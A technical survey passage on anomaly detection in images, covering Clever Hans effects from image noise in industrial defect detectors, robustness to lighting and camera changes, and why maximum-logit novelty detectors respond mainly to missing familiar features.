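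*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) reported similar findings after applying LIME and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, to a generative detector that reconstructs images. In several correctly flagged images, the heatmaps were strongest in normal areas, and in one image both methods gave low scores to a damaged thread. The effect therefore doesn't depend on LRP, although LIME and SHAP partly disagreed with each other, and both work by altering the image, so they could share a bias.

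The choice of attribution method can matter more than any property of the detector. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, during which attackers manipulated known components. They explained the alarms of one variational autoencoder with several methods and counted how many of the manipulated components each method ranked in its top three.

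KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, found 5.5% of them. It replaces some readings with values from other times, which can create impossible combinations, such as a running pump with no flow. Mishra and colleagues' method takes each sensor's replacement from normal periods when the other sensors had similar readings, and it found 53.7%. The detector's AUROC was 0.954 in both cases. If we subtract these shares from the AUROC, as in the Clever Hans score, the same detector gets 90 with KernelSHAP and 42 with the other method.

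An operator wants to find the manipulated sensor, but an attribution that identifies it doesn't necessarily describe the detector, which could have responded to another sensor. To test whether an attribution is faithful, one has to change the highlighted part of the input and measure the score again.

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, measured both properties. They trained autoencoders on the sound of an industrial wood planer and explained the alarms with six methods. They compared the explanations with experts' marks of the abnormal seconds in 46 recordings. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted moments with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded how far the total error fell. Different methods did best on the two measures. For an autoencoder trained to fill in masked parts of its input, a gradient-based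 saliency map matched the experts' marks best, while the plain map of reconstruction errors was the most faithful. However, the faithfulness test is biased towards error maps, because replacing the moments with the largest errors by their reconstructions removes those errors almost by definition.

Building the explanation into the score can avoid the need to approximate the detector. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* does this for numerical tables by looking for directions along which a point stands out, and it reports that these directions explain alarms more accurately and faithfully than SHAP or LIME. But the density estimator's heatmap, which also comes almost directly from its scoring formula, doesn't show whether the hole or the grain pushed the board's score above the threshold.

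Lee's study shows how much a heatmap can differ from the basis of a decision. It examined Clef-flash, a large model that answers questions about an image with probabilities and can detect defects without training on the product. The model achieved an AUROC of 0.924 on MVTec AD. People often read attention as a map of the parts of an image a model uses, but attention in the component that makes the decision tended to be lower on defect pixels than on others, with an average AUROC of 0.391. This would be a serious case by the reasoning of the Clever Hans score.

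Lee then hid the image from this attention completely, and no decisions changed at the default threshold. The image influenced the decisions by another route. When he replaced one block of the image at a time with the matching block from a normal product, the decision did depend on the region of the defect, clearly in 6 of the 15 products. In 2 products the effect went the other way, and in the other 7 the test showed no clear effect. Someone relying on the attention map would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored defects in general.

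Making the same replacement on the wooden boards, with clean wood over the holes, would show how much of the density estimator's success depends on the holes. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't try this in 2020, but the same group did alter the images in a later paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), after an analysis of spatial frequencies pointed to fine detail as the likely cause.

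## Industrial detectors that relied on image noise

Kauffmann and colleagues made a detector miss more defects by removing much of the noise from its test images. They changed only the method for shrinking the images, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The work appeared as a preprint in August 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025). The figures below are from the preprint.

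### A detector that compares pixels

The detector, D2Neighbors, compares an image $x$ with the training images $u_1,\dots,u_N$ pixel by pixel, without first extracting features. Its score is a soft minimum of the squared distances, which is the kernel density score from the 2020 study up to a constant. The preprint sets the parameter $\gamma$ so that, on average, the weight is spread over the equivalent of 25% of the training images. With 200 training images, the score behaves roughly like an average over the 50 nearest. Each image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all.

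Such a simple detector fails on most products, but on five of the 15 categories in MVTec AD it reached F1 scores of about 0.9 or more. These were bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, and the study kept only these five. The F1 score combines missed defects and false alarms at one threshold:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{defects caught}}{2\times\text{defects caught}+\text{false alarms}+\text{defects missed}}$$

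F1 is 1 for a perfect detector, but it can also be high for a useless one if most test images are defective. The standard test sets for the five categories contain 403 defective and 100 good images. Flagging every image as defective would give an average F1 of 0.88, including 0.90 on capsules and 0.92 on pills. D2Neighbors scored 0.91 and 0.92 on those two, which is barely evidence that it can detect their defects.

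### Dividing a score among frequencies

A heatmap looks the same whether the score comes from a stain or from fine grain covering the same pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues also divided the score among spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next.

To do this, they used a virtual inspection layer, which *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) introduced for measurements over time. The layer converts the image into frequencies and then back into the same image, so the detector's score doesn't change. Between the two steps, an attribution method can calculate how much each frequency contributed to the score.

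The conversion is a discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns $v_1,v_2,\dots$ The patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so $\sum_k v_kv_k^\top$ is the identity matrix. Inserting it into the squared length of a difference $\Delta=x-u_j$ changes nothing:

$$\|\Delta\|^2=\Delta^\top\Big(\sum_k v_kv_k^\top\Big)\Delta=\sum_k\left(v_k^\top\Delta\right)^2$$

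Each term on the right is the contribution of one frequency. Pixel $i$ accounts for $\Delta_i\,v_{ki}\,(v_k^\top\Delta)$ of it.

For example, an image with two pixels has two patterns, the average $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the contrast $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. If the test image differs from a training image by $\Delta=(3,1)$, the squared distance of 10 divides as follows:

| | Average (low frequency) | Contrast (high frequency) | Total |
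|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The row totals are the ordinary pixel heatmap, and the column totals are the frequency attribution. The −1 appears because the second pixel differs in the opposite direction to the contrast pattern.

For the whole detector, the soft minimum first gives each training image $j$ a share $R_j$ of the score. Writing $\Delta_j$ for the difference from that image, the contribution of pixel $i$ at frequency $k$ is

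$$R_{ik}=\sum_j\frac{\Delta_{ji}\,v_{ki}\,(v_k^\top\Delta_j)}{\|\Delta_j\|^2}\,R_j.$$

The preprint adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Apart from the effect of this constant, the contributions add up exactly to the score.

This works because squared length, unlike other distances, is the same in any set of perpendicular coordinates. In the example, the absolute differences add up to 4 over the pixels but 4.24 over the patterns, and the fourth powers add up to 82 over the pixels but 68 over the patterns.

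### What the high frequencies contained

Most of the heat in the pixel heatmaps fell on the defects. A smaller share, which the preprint calls "non-negligible", fell on the background, and the joint attributions traced it mainly to high frequencies. The defects showed up mostly in the middle frequencies. The detector responded at high frequencies to the border of a bottle, the printing on a capsule, specks on a pill, the stripes in wood and the hairs of a toothbrush.

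The preprint charts these contributions but gives no overall percentage for the irrelevant part. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the authors' institute, BIFOLD, describes the scores as "largely supported" by irrelevant high frequencies. This goes further than the preprint, which attributes the alarms largely to pixels inside the defects.

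### Cleaner images and missed defects

The original photographs are larger than 224 × 224 pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues shrank them. For training and the first test, they used nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one original pixel for each new one and discards the others. For a second test, they resized the test images with antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels, and left the trained detector unchanged. This simulates a factory that updates its image software after installing the detector.

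Shrinking a photograph from 896 to 224 pixels on each side replaces every block of 16 pixels with one. Averaging the block divides the variance of independent noise by 16, while keeping only one of its pixels leaves the variance unchanged. The averaged image looks better to a person.

The distance between two noisy images includes the noise of both. Suppose the noise in the test image and the noise in the training images each add 50 to the score, and an operator sets the threshold at 115. Antialiasing then removes the noise from the test image only:

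| Product | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 50 |
| Small defect, adding 30 | 130 | 80 |
| Large defect, adding 80 | 180 | 130 |

The detector flagged both defective products before the change but now misses the one with the small defect, even though that defect still adds 30 to the score. The AUROC is still 1, and lowering the threshold to 65 would make every decision correct again. More noise would push good products over the threshold. BIFOLD also notes that detectors of this kind can both miss defects and flag good products.

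The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five categories. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_4$ versions of D2Neighbors replace the squared pixel differences with absolute differences and fourth powers, respectively. The last two columns are for detectors with an added blur layer.

| Detector | Original | Antialiased | With blur, original | With blur, antialiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors ($\ell_2$) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
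| D2Neighbors ($\ell_1$) | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors ($\ell_4$) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The standard D2Neighbors model's score fell most on wood, from 0.93 to 0.67, and on capsules, from 0.91 to 0.73. Wood has fine grain everywhere, and the capsules lie on a rough surface that makes the background noisy. The model's score on pills hardly changed.

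But D2Neighbors was not a good detector even before the change. A false negative rate of 4% and an F1 of 0.92 on these test sets imply that it flagged roughly half of the good products. Its threshold was low enough to catch nearly all the defective products, but the cleaner images then lowered many of their scores below it.

Unlike D2Neighbors, PatchCore compares a classifier's patch embeddings and scores an image by its most anomalous patch. Its average fell mainly because F1 on toothbrushes dropped from 0.89 to 0.64. The other four categories lost between 0.01 and 0.04. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that PatchCore's features respond strongly to the pattern of the bristles, and that antialiasing weakens the thin, bent hairs that mark a defect until PatchCore no longer detects them. This is plausible, but they didn't compute a frequency attribution for PatchCore, and the toothbrush test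 set has only 42 images.

PatchCore's starting score was also unusually low. Roth and colleagues had reported only 42 errors on all 1,725 test images of MVTec AD at the best F1 threshold, or an F1 of about 0.98. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to nearest-neighbour resizing, which made PatchCore worse even before anyone changed the test images.

### The choice of norm

Squaring makes large differences count for more than small ones, and higher powers do so even more. Take the wooden board from the earlier example, with 50,000 grain pixels that each differ from normal by 0.1 and 100 defect pixels that differ by 1:

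| Power of the difference | Grain | Defect | Defect's share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 95% |

A detector that uses fourth powers should therefore depend least on widespread noise, and one that uses absolute differences should depend on it most. The averages after the change follow this order, with 0.83 for the fourth power, 0.80 for the square and 0.74 for the absolute difference.

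The order comes almost entirely from one category, capsules, where the three versions scored 0.88, 0.73 and 0.45 after the change. Averaged over the other four categories, they scored 0.81, 0.82 and 0.82. The preprint calls the fourth-power version generally the most resilient across all categories, but on toothbrushes it lost more than the other two, falling from 0.90 to 0.75. Fourth powers reduce the influence of small, widespread differences, but they also make a detector depend on a few extreme pixels, and averaging neighbouring pixels weakens those extremes too.

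### The blur repair

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the detectors by blurring all training and test images with an 11 × 11 Gaussian filter before they reached the model. Antialiasing then makes little difference, because the blur has already removed most of the detail that antialiasing would remove. After this change, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and from 0.85 to 0.96 for PatchCore.

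Blurring the original images slightly improved D2Neighbors, from 0.92 to 0.94, and improved PatchCore from 0.92 to 0.97. If D2Neighbors had needed the high frequencies to tell defective products from good ones, blurring should have made it worse. The defects were therefore detectable without the fine detail. The noise mattered mainly because the threshold had been set with it included, as in the example with scores of 100 and 130.

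This Clever Hans effect differs from that of a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark. The watermark separates the photographs of horses from the others, so the classifier fails without it. Noise that adds the same amount to every score doesn't help the detector tell defective images from normal ones, so removing it only makes the old threshold wrong. Setting a new threshold on antialiased images and measuring F1 again would show how much of the loss came from the old threshold. The preprint reports neither that test nor the AUROC after the change. Some real loss of separation is likely, at least where the defect is as thin as a hair.

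Blurring isn't a safe fix for every product either, because some defects consist of fine detail. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) compared detectors for industrial inspection in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* and tested PatchCore on images of different sizes from 12 categories. Its average AUROC rose from 0.883 at 128 × 128 pixels to 0.916 at 256 × 256 and 0.941 at 512 × 512. With the threshold set to miss 2% of the defective parts, it correctly passed 33% of the good parts at the smallest size and 60% at the largest. The larger images contain more high frequencies and evidently gave PatchCore more information about defects. Some other detectors did worse at the largest size, so whether fine detail helps or hurts depends on the detector.

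### Whether the flaw lies in the model or the data

As in 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues blame the model more than the data, but this time they name its "inductive biases", the assumptions built into a model and its training. The formula for D2Neighbors supports this explanation, because squared distance gives every frequency the same weight and the only adjustable number is $\gamma$. No collection of normal images could therefore teach the detector to ignore grain. More photographs would hardly help, because independent noise in two images of 150,528 values each almost never matches by chance.

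Adding clean images to the noisy training set would not solve the problem either. In the example with the threshold of 115, if the nearest training images dominate the score, a clean good product would then score close to 0 and a clean product with a small defect about 30. But a noisy good product would still score about 50, higher than the clean defective one. A factory that uses only antialiased images could retrain the detector on those, but it would have to retrain again whenever the images change.

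The evidence is weaker for detectors in general. The preprint suggests that supervised networks learn to filter out irrelevant frequencies and that anomaly detectors lack this ability. PatchCore doesn't fit this explanation well, because its features come from a supervised classifier and it still lost accuracy. Neither the preprint nor the 2020 study varied the training data while keeping the model fixed. The preprint also chose its five categories because D2Neighbors did well on them, so its results provide little evidence about products where only deep detectors work.

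### Real changes of camera and lighting

No independent group appears to have repeated the resizing experiment, but several have tested how detectors respond to other changes in the images. Baitieva and colleagues compared eight detectors under simulated changes, such as added noise, blur, shadows, and shifts in colour and perspective. They also used photographs of aero-engine blades taken with real changes in background, lighting or camera angle. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors.

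| Detector | How it works | 12 categories, unchanged | 12 categories, simulated changes | Blades, unchanged | Blades, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Memory bank | 0.916 | 0.744 | 0.719 | 0.703 |
| RD4AD | Student network imitates a teacher | 0.907 | 0.486 | 0.807 | 0.770 |
| MMR | Reconstructs masked parts | 0.912 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.818 |
| MSFlow | Normalizing flow | 0.879 | 0.536 | 0.622 | 0.507 |
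| GLASS | Learns from synthetic defects | 0.863 | 0.559 | 0.727 | 0.556 |

A new threshold can't recover these losses in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked. A change that affects all images equally can leave the ranking intact, but one that affects only some of them can alter it. In the earlier example, a good product in a noisy photograph scored 100, while one with a small defect in a clean photograph scored 80.

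PatchCore lost the least performance under both kinds of change. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that this is because it doesn't use the first block of its pretrained network, whereas RD4AD and MSFlow do. Early layers respond to fine local detail, so this would fit the high-frequency explanation, but nobody has shown that the first block causes the losses.

Comparisons between benchmarks can exaggerate the effect of changed conditions. *SPARC* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.991 for PatchCore on MVTec AD and 0.710 on the engine blades, and warns that such gaps also reflect differences in products and defects. In the test by Baitieva and colleagues, PatchCore reached only 0.719 on blades photographed under unchanged conditions, and the real changes lowered its score by just 0.016. The same caution applies to Dinomaly, a newer detector that scores 0.996 on MVTec AD. According to *Visual Anomaly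 Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025), it scored 0.813 on a collection with 120 combinations of camera angle and lighting. Some defects that are visible under direct light don't show up in photographs taken under diffuse light, so no detector could find them there.

Newer benchmarks allow better comparisons because they include photographs of the same kinds of product under several conditions. *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) presents one for industrial inspection. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents another, with more than 8,000 images from eight inspection tasks, including test images taken under changed lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) cites a 51.1% drop in MSFlow's score when the lighting varied. The score measures how well the heatmap covers each defect while marking few normal pixels.

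Not every lighting change does this much damage. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of a newer detector on the same dataset. Overexposure raised their AUROC by about one percentage point, while another lighting change lowered it by 1.7 points for one version and 5.1 for the other. These figures come from a single training run, with only 4 to 12 normal images per product and condition, so small differences mean little.

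Lighting changes can also cause false alarms instead of missed defects. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) darkened and zoomed out photographs of correctly assembled products. At the strongest settings, two detectors, CSAD and SALAD, gave most of these normal images higher anomaly scores than the median unaltered image of an anomaly. A third detector, which compares evidence for normal classes with evidence for known types of anomaly, kept its AUROC. The paper's hypothesis is that a change in the photograph affects both sides of this comparison, whereas it increases a distance from normal data. For detectors that measure such a distance, the paper suggests monitoring the camera and lighting and setting a separate threshold for each condition.

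*NFAD* (2026) is closer to the blur repair. It estimates the directions in which an image's features move when the photograph changes but the product stays the same, and removes those directions from the features. Unlike blurring, which discards high frequencies even when a defect consists of them, this method can in principle discard only what varies with the camera. It improved robustness to simulated corruptions, including some it had not modelled.

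## Object classifiers that detect missing features, not new ones

PatchCore uses the middle layers of an image classifier and ignores the predicted class. Other detectors use the classifier's final outputs and suit novel-category detection, for example when a wildlife camera photographs a bird species missing from the classifier's training data. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that these detectors work because a novel object lacks features the classifier has learned, and that the object's new features contribute little.

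### The maximum logit as an anomaly score

An object classifier turns an image into an embedding $z$, the activations of its last hidden layer. For each class $k$ it then computes a logit, which is a weighted sum of these activations:

$$\ell_k=\sum_j w_{kj}z_j$$

The classifier picks the class with the largest logit. A softmax usually turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A detector can skip the softmax and flag images whose largest logit is low, using $-\max_k\ell_k$ as the anomaly score. This requires no further training of the classifier. Vaze and colleagues reported in 2021 that a well-trained classifier used this way performs about as well as methods designed to detect novel categories.

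Skipping the softmax keeps information that the probabilities lose, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 7 give the top class a probability of 95%, and so do logits of 4 and 1, but the maximum logit is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second.

The Familiarity Hypothesis holds that the maximum logit succeeds "primarily by detecting the absence of familiar features in an image". Suppose a class has five features, each with a weight of 2 and an activation of 1 when the feature is present, and an operator flags images whose largest logit is below 7:

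| Object | Familiar features present | Largest logit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known object | 5 of 5 | 10 | No |
| Novel object | 2 of 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Known object with a strange part added | 5 of 5 | 10 | No |

The detector catches the novel object because three features are missing. The strange part does not change the logit, so the detector misses it. This can happen because no unit in the embedding responds to the part, or because the units that do have zero weight for this class.

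Dietterich and Guyer expect the same failure when a novel object appears next to a familiar one, since the familiar object alone can produce a high logit. They suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. They also predict that an attacker could easily hide a novel object by altering the image to raise a single logit. They didn't test either prediction.

### Smaller embeddings and fewer active features

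If familiar features are missing, the embeddings of novel objects should contain smaller numbers. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and found that embeddings of the other four had a much smaller norm (length). Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on the same kind of split and counted about 10 activations above 1 for images of known classes and about 6 for images of novel classes. The novel classes had fewer activations above every threshold except the very lowest. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the known classes formed six clusters away from the centre, while most novel images stayed in the middle.

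Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also found smaller embeddings for unfamiliar images, on both CIFAR-10 and bird photographs. They then recorded the strongest activation in each of the four blocks of a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the other six classes looked like normal test images in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. Activations for house numbers from SVHN were clearly unusual in the early blocks but became more similar to normal ones in later blocks. So a difference that appears in the early layers can be much weaker by the time the network computes its logits.

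Unknown images don't have smaller embedding norms than known images in every network. A method called PostMax divides the maximum logit by the norm of the embedding, because its developers had observed larger norms for unknown images. If unknown images always had smaller norms, this division would raise their scores relative to known images and make detection worse. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) compared PostMax with the plain maximum logit on five networks trained on ImageNet, with four sets of unknown images each. PostMax did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that the norms follow no consistent pattern, since some known classes have smaller norms than unknown images and others have larger ones.

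This makes the norm weaker evidence for the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. A novel object can lack the features of every known class and still have an embedding with a large norm if it strongly activates an unusual mix of other features.

### Blurring the object

Low activations could also come from an unusual background. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight categories, including dogs, boats and bicycles, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and motorbikes, as novel. Only 3,794 of the photographs were suitable, so they added 295,434 ImageNet images of matching categories.

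For each image they made a copy in which the object was heavily blurred and the background unchanged. If blurring lowers a feature's activation by more than 0.02 on average over the images of a class, the feature is a presence feature for that class. If blurring raises it by more than 0.02, it is an absence feature, which is more active when the object's details are missing. All other features are neutral. Combining this with the sign of the feature's weight gives four types:

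| Feature type | Activation after blurring | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the logit | Loss in image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Lowers it | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Lowers it | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Raises it | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Raises it | 0.130 |

If the hypothesis is right, a novel object should affect the logit much as blurring a known one does, so the first two types should account for most of the loss. The last column of the table shows the total loss for each type in image 838, which had the lowest maximum logit of the 857 novel images. A feature's loss is its average contribution $w_{kj}z_j$ over known images of the predicted class minus its contribution in image 838. The losses add up to 7.526, of which positive presence features account for 83%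 and the first two types together for 98%.

Image 838 is an extreme case, but the other novel images follow the same pattern. Positive presence features explained nearly all the variation in their scores. The detector is most likely to miss the novel images with the highest logits. For these images, the loss from positive presence features was negative, meaning that they activated the features of a known class more strongly than typical members of that class did.

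Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Activations in such networks are usually zero or positive, so a large logit comes mainly from features with positive weights, and a low one means that these features are weak. The small effect of features with negative weights is more informative. A detector could respond to something new if it activated features that lower the predicted class's logit, but negative presence features lowered the logit for image 838 by only 0.130.

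However, the breakdown omits neutral features. A feature that responds only to novel objects would count as neutral by this test, because blurring a dog can't affect a feature that dogs never activate. Adding up the losses from neutral features would show whether any of them lowered the logit.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures an embedding's distance from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features vary. This method uses the same scaling for every class, while each class's logit gives weight to the features that matter for that class. The table shows the AUROC for both methods, the largest softmax probability, and DICE, which keeps only the most important 10% of the weights.

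| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| DICE | 0.868 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.733 |

The prediction was clearly correct, but the Mahalanobis method could also fail for a reason that has little to do with familiarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, improved the method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions of the embedding that best separated normal images from the anomalies in question. The embeddings therefore contained signs of novelty that the other directions had obscured. A real detector can't make this selection because it would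 need the anomalies in advance.

The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would cause false alarms. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer reused the blurred photographs. The AUROC for telling novel objects from known ones fell from 0.671 with normal photographs to 0.540 when the known objects were blurred. The drop is real, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. But a detector of new features might also flag a large blurred patch, because nothing like it occurs in ordinary photographs. Covering the object with ordinary background would be a better test, because it would remove familiar features without adding strange ones.

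The third prediction was that training on additional classes would improve detection by producing more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer picked 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as novel, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the logits of the 10 known classes. The additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

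The features also became more specialized. In the network trained on 10 classes, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known test images. With 90 classes, many features were active less often, five of them on at most 2% of the images. But novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, and the Mahalanobis method reached only 0.588. The richer features therefore mainly helped the score based on the features of one class at a time.

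The gain may depend on how similar the additional classes are to the novel ones. CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of five related classes, so 80 additional classes chosen at random nearly always include some from the same groups as the novel ones. Dietterich and Guyer didn't repeat the experiment without the related classes.

Dietterich and Guyer suspect that detecting familiarity is an inherent consequence of learning features from data that lacks the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among either only vertical or only horizontal stripes, and the animals were later virtually blind to contours in the other direction. The comparison is suggestive at best, but the argument is plausible, because training does not push a network to develop features for things absent from its training data. As a possible solution, Dietterich and Guyer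 propose a general detector of interesting image content. A region that it flags but that activates few learned features could then be a novel object.

### Novel species that resemble familiar ones

If the detector looks for missing features, it should do worst on novel objects that share most of their features with a known class. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, tested this with iNat2021, which contains 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained classifiers from scratch on 745 bird species and sorted all other species by their taxonomic distance from the nearest training species. A species at distance 1 belongs to the same genus as a training species, while one at distance 7 is a plant or a fungus.

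The maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.680 for novel birds at distance 1, and 0.753 in the equivalent insect test. Detection generally improved with distance. Lang and colleagues call the problem the "familiarity trap", in which the classifier confidently mistakes a novel species for a similar known one. The worked example shows why, because a novel bird with all five features of a known species gets a logit of 10 whatever other features it has.

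Detection worsened again between distances 6 and 7. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants often appear in the background of the bird and insect photographs used for training. If so, some of the features that produce a high logit describe a bird's surroundings, so a picture of leaves can get a high logit even with no animal in it.

Despite the trap, the maximum logit was the best of the three scores for all but the most distant species. At distance 7, the disagreement among five separately trained classifiers did best. The third score was the distance to the nearest training embedding. A familiarity score can therefore miss many close relatives even when it is the best available method for detecting them.

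Lang and colleagues also tried to remove the features that related species share. They trained a network to recognise species while penalising it if the genus, family or order could be predicted from its embedding. This raised the AUROC for novel birds at distance 1 from 0.680 to 0.699, but worsened detection of distant species. The gain fits the explanation, but its small size shows how hard it is to separate a bird from its relatives using only features that distinguish known species.

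### Measuring what the encoder leaves unexplained

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, accept the hypothesis and try to correct the weakness it implies. They add two scores together:

$$A(x)=F(x)+w\,G(x)$$

The familiarity score $F$ is the sum of the distances from the image's embedding to the two nearest embeddings of normal images. The novelty score $G$ measures how much of the image did not affect the network's output, and $w$ balances the two scores.

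Computing $G$ requires a special type of network, called B-cos. An ordinary unit with weights $w$ outputs $\|x\|\|w\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between its input and its weights. A B-cos unit raises the size of the cosine to a power, here 1.5. A cosine of 0.9 then counts as 0.85, but one of 0.5 counts as only 0.35, so an input has to match the weights closely to produce a strong output. For any one image, the whole network reduces to a single set of weights $W(x)$ on the pixels, and training pushes these weights to resemble the parts of the image that matter for the output. The novelty score is

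$$G(x)=1-\cos\angle\left(W(x),x\right).$$

If $W(x)$ matches the image perfectly, $G$ is 0. If the image consists of two equally strong, unrelated patterns and $W(x)$ matches only one of them, the cosine is 0.71 and $G$ is 0.29. A strange part can therefore raise the score even if no unit in the embedding responds to it.

According to the abstract, the method reduces false negatives by up to 40% on challenging benchmarks, but the results section and its chart report about 40% fewer "false positives". These are probably the same errors, because another caption in the paper uses "false positives" for anomalies that score too low, which are usually called false negatives. The reduction also depends on thresholds that Sivaprasad and Fritz chose using the correct answers, which no user would have.

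The gains in AUROC are smaller. The paper's results on its eight benchmarks average 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method. (The paper gives the average as 0.953, which doesn't match the individual figures.) A comparison with and without the novelty score $G$ is more informative. Each CIFAR-10 class in turn served as normal data, and the anomalies came from the most similar CIFAR-100 class. Adding $G$ improved detection for seven of the ten classes and made no difference for the other three. With dogs as normal data and wolves as anomalies, the reported accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

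These results support the claim that familiarity alone misses some anomalies, but $G$ doesn't measure only novelty. It doesn't compare the image with normal data, so an ordinary background that the network ignores also raises it. For anomalies of meaning, such as the wolves, Sivaprasad and Fritz also compute $G$ from features in a later layer instead of pixels. That version can reveal only what the earlier layers have represented.

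On MVTec AD, the combined method reached 0.893, well below the 0.991 the paper cites for PatchCore, which has no separate novelty score. Sivaprasad and Fritz point out that when a method compares small patches, a new feature can appear only by displacing a familiar one. A scratch, for example, hides the familiar features of its patch, while a strange part added to a whole object can leave all the features that identify the object visible.

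### Features suppressed by small weights

Rabinowitz and colleagues give a different reason why the maximum logit misses new features. Their attenuation hypothesis is that the embedding often responds to a novel object, but the classifier's last layer discards the response. To keep classes apart, training gives each class small weights for features that matter mainly to other classes, so an unknown object can activate those features in unusual ways without much effect on the logit.

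Their method, COSTARR, compares an image with its predicted class both before and after this weighting. It joins the embedding $z$ and the weighted activations $z\odot w_k$ into one vector $C$, whose average over training images of the class is $\bar C_k$. The score is

$$S=\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\angle(C,\bar C_k)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the maximum logit rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Low scores indicate unknown objects.

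In the earlier example, suppose the strange part activates a sixth feature at 3, and that feature has a weight of 0 for the predicted class. If logits range from 0 to 10, the known object scores 1.00, the novel object 0.33 and the object with the strange part 0.93. The strange part now lowers the score, though perhaps by no more than scores normally vary between known objects. If no unit responds to the part, the score stays at 1.00, and only a method that returns to the image, such as Sivaprasad and Fritz's, could detect it.

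Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 40 images of one ImageNet class and the unknown images that a large network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 9% lower for the unknown images than for the known ones (8.143 versus 8.959), while the average COSTARR score was 43% lower (0.369 versus 0.647). COSTARR also performed best on all five networks in a test that fixed the threshold in advance using other images.

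Tests with parts of the method removed support the attenuation hypothesis less clearly. The table shows results for NINCO, a set of images of unknown objects that researchers checked for overlap with ImageNet. A detector scores higher both for naming known objects correctly and for rejecting unknown ones.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
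| Similarity after weighting only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Similarity before weighting only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

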